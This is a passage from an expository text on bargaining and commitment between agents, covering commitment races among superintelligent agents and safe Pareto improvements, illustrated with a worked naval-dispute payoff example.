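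This rule also allows for honest disagreement. Suppose Bob sincerely believes that s = 2.02 is fair, while Alice believes that s = 1.85 is. His demand would give him a gain of 0.86, but she thinks he is entitled to only 0.68, so she can accept about 79% of the time. They lose the compromise in about one case in five, which is much better than war. But an agent must be able to commit to the rule before it learns what the other has demanded. Otherwise, once it faces the demand, it will do better by accepting.

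*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. By 16 April 2025, its author had found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and withdrawn the claim that resisting commitment races is easy. The author still hoped that, if both sides race and their commitments conflict slightly, the proposed solution could stop the conflict from becoming a disaster.

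### Improving every outcome at once

Players who can't agree on how to resolve a game may still be able to agree to replace it with another that they would play in the same way, but in which every outcome is at least as good for everyone and some are better. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 and called such replacements safe Pareto improvements.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give the example of two countries that both claim a stretch of newly navigable sea. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they control the area jointly and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they go to war and get −10 each. If both countries expect to get 5, they won't agree on an outcome, because no outcome gives 5 to both.

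The countries can, however, agree to settle the dispute on paper. Each secretly writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their answers at the same time. They have promised beforehand how they will act for each combination of answers.

| What they write | Payoffs if they had simply done it | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
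| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff *v* has become 0.6v + 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, which doesn't fit this formula. An even chance of war or joint control yields −4.) To produce the payoffs 5 and 2, each country also claims the other's waters, which neither would choose to do by itself. If both do so and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. The country that wrote "navy" gets the 8 with probability 2/3, so its expected payoff is 5 and the other's is 2.

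The new game has the same strategic structure as the old one, so a country that would have sent its navy should write "navy". Whatever would have happened, neither country is worse off under the agreement and at least one is better off. This assumes that players never choose an act when another would be better for them whatever the others did, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The method works more widely if players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, because they can then agree to replace any wasteful outcome with a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this is possible whenever a wasteful outcome remains after removing the acts that nobody would choose.

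Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players promise to do other things as well. They can pay each other, make contracts with outsiders that depend on what the players write, or destroy some of their own utility. Destroying utility can keep the new game in proportion to the old one. Sometimes the only way to raise one player's payoff in an outcome also raises the other's by too much, and the second player then has to destroy the excess. In tests on randomly generated games, these additions made safe improvements considerably more common and larger, and payments between the players helped the most. When players can make contracts with outsiders, safe improvements exist for almost every game in which the players' interests aren't completely opposed.

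The method wouldn't help Alice and Bob much. Suppose that without an agreement they might end up at s = 1.3 or s = 2.4, depending on who gives way. Both outcomes are efficient, so a safe improvement would have to leave their payoffs unchanged. The new payoffs must also be a straight-line function of the old ones, as 0.6v + 2 was, and a straight-line function that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged. The agreement therefore couldn't improve the outcome in which neither gives way, even if Alice and Bob could burn utility. Payments or contracts with outsiders might overcome this limit, but both require contact, as does revealing what one has written on a piece of paper.
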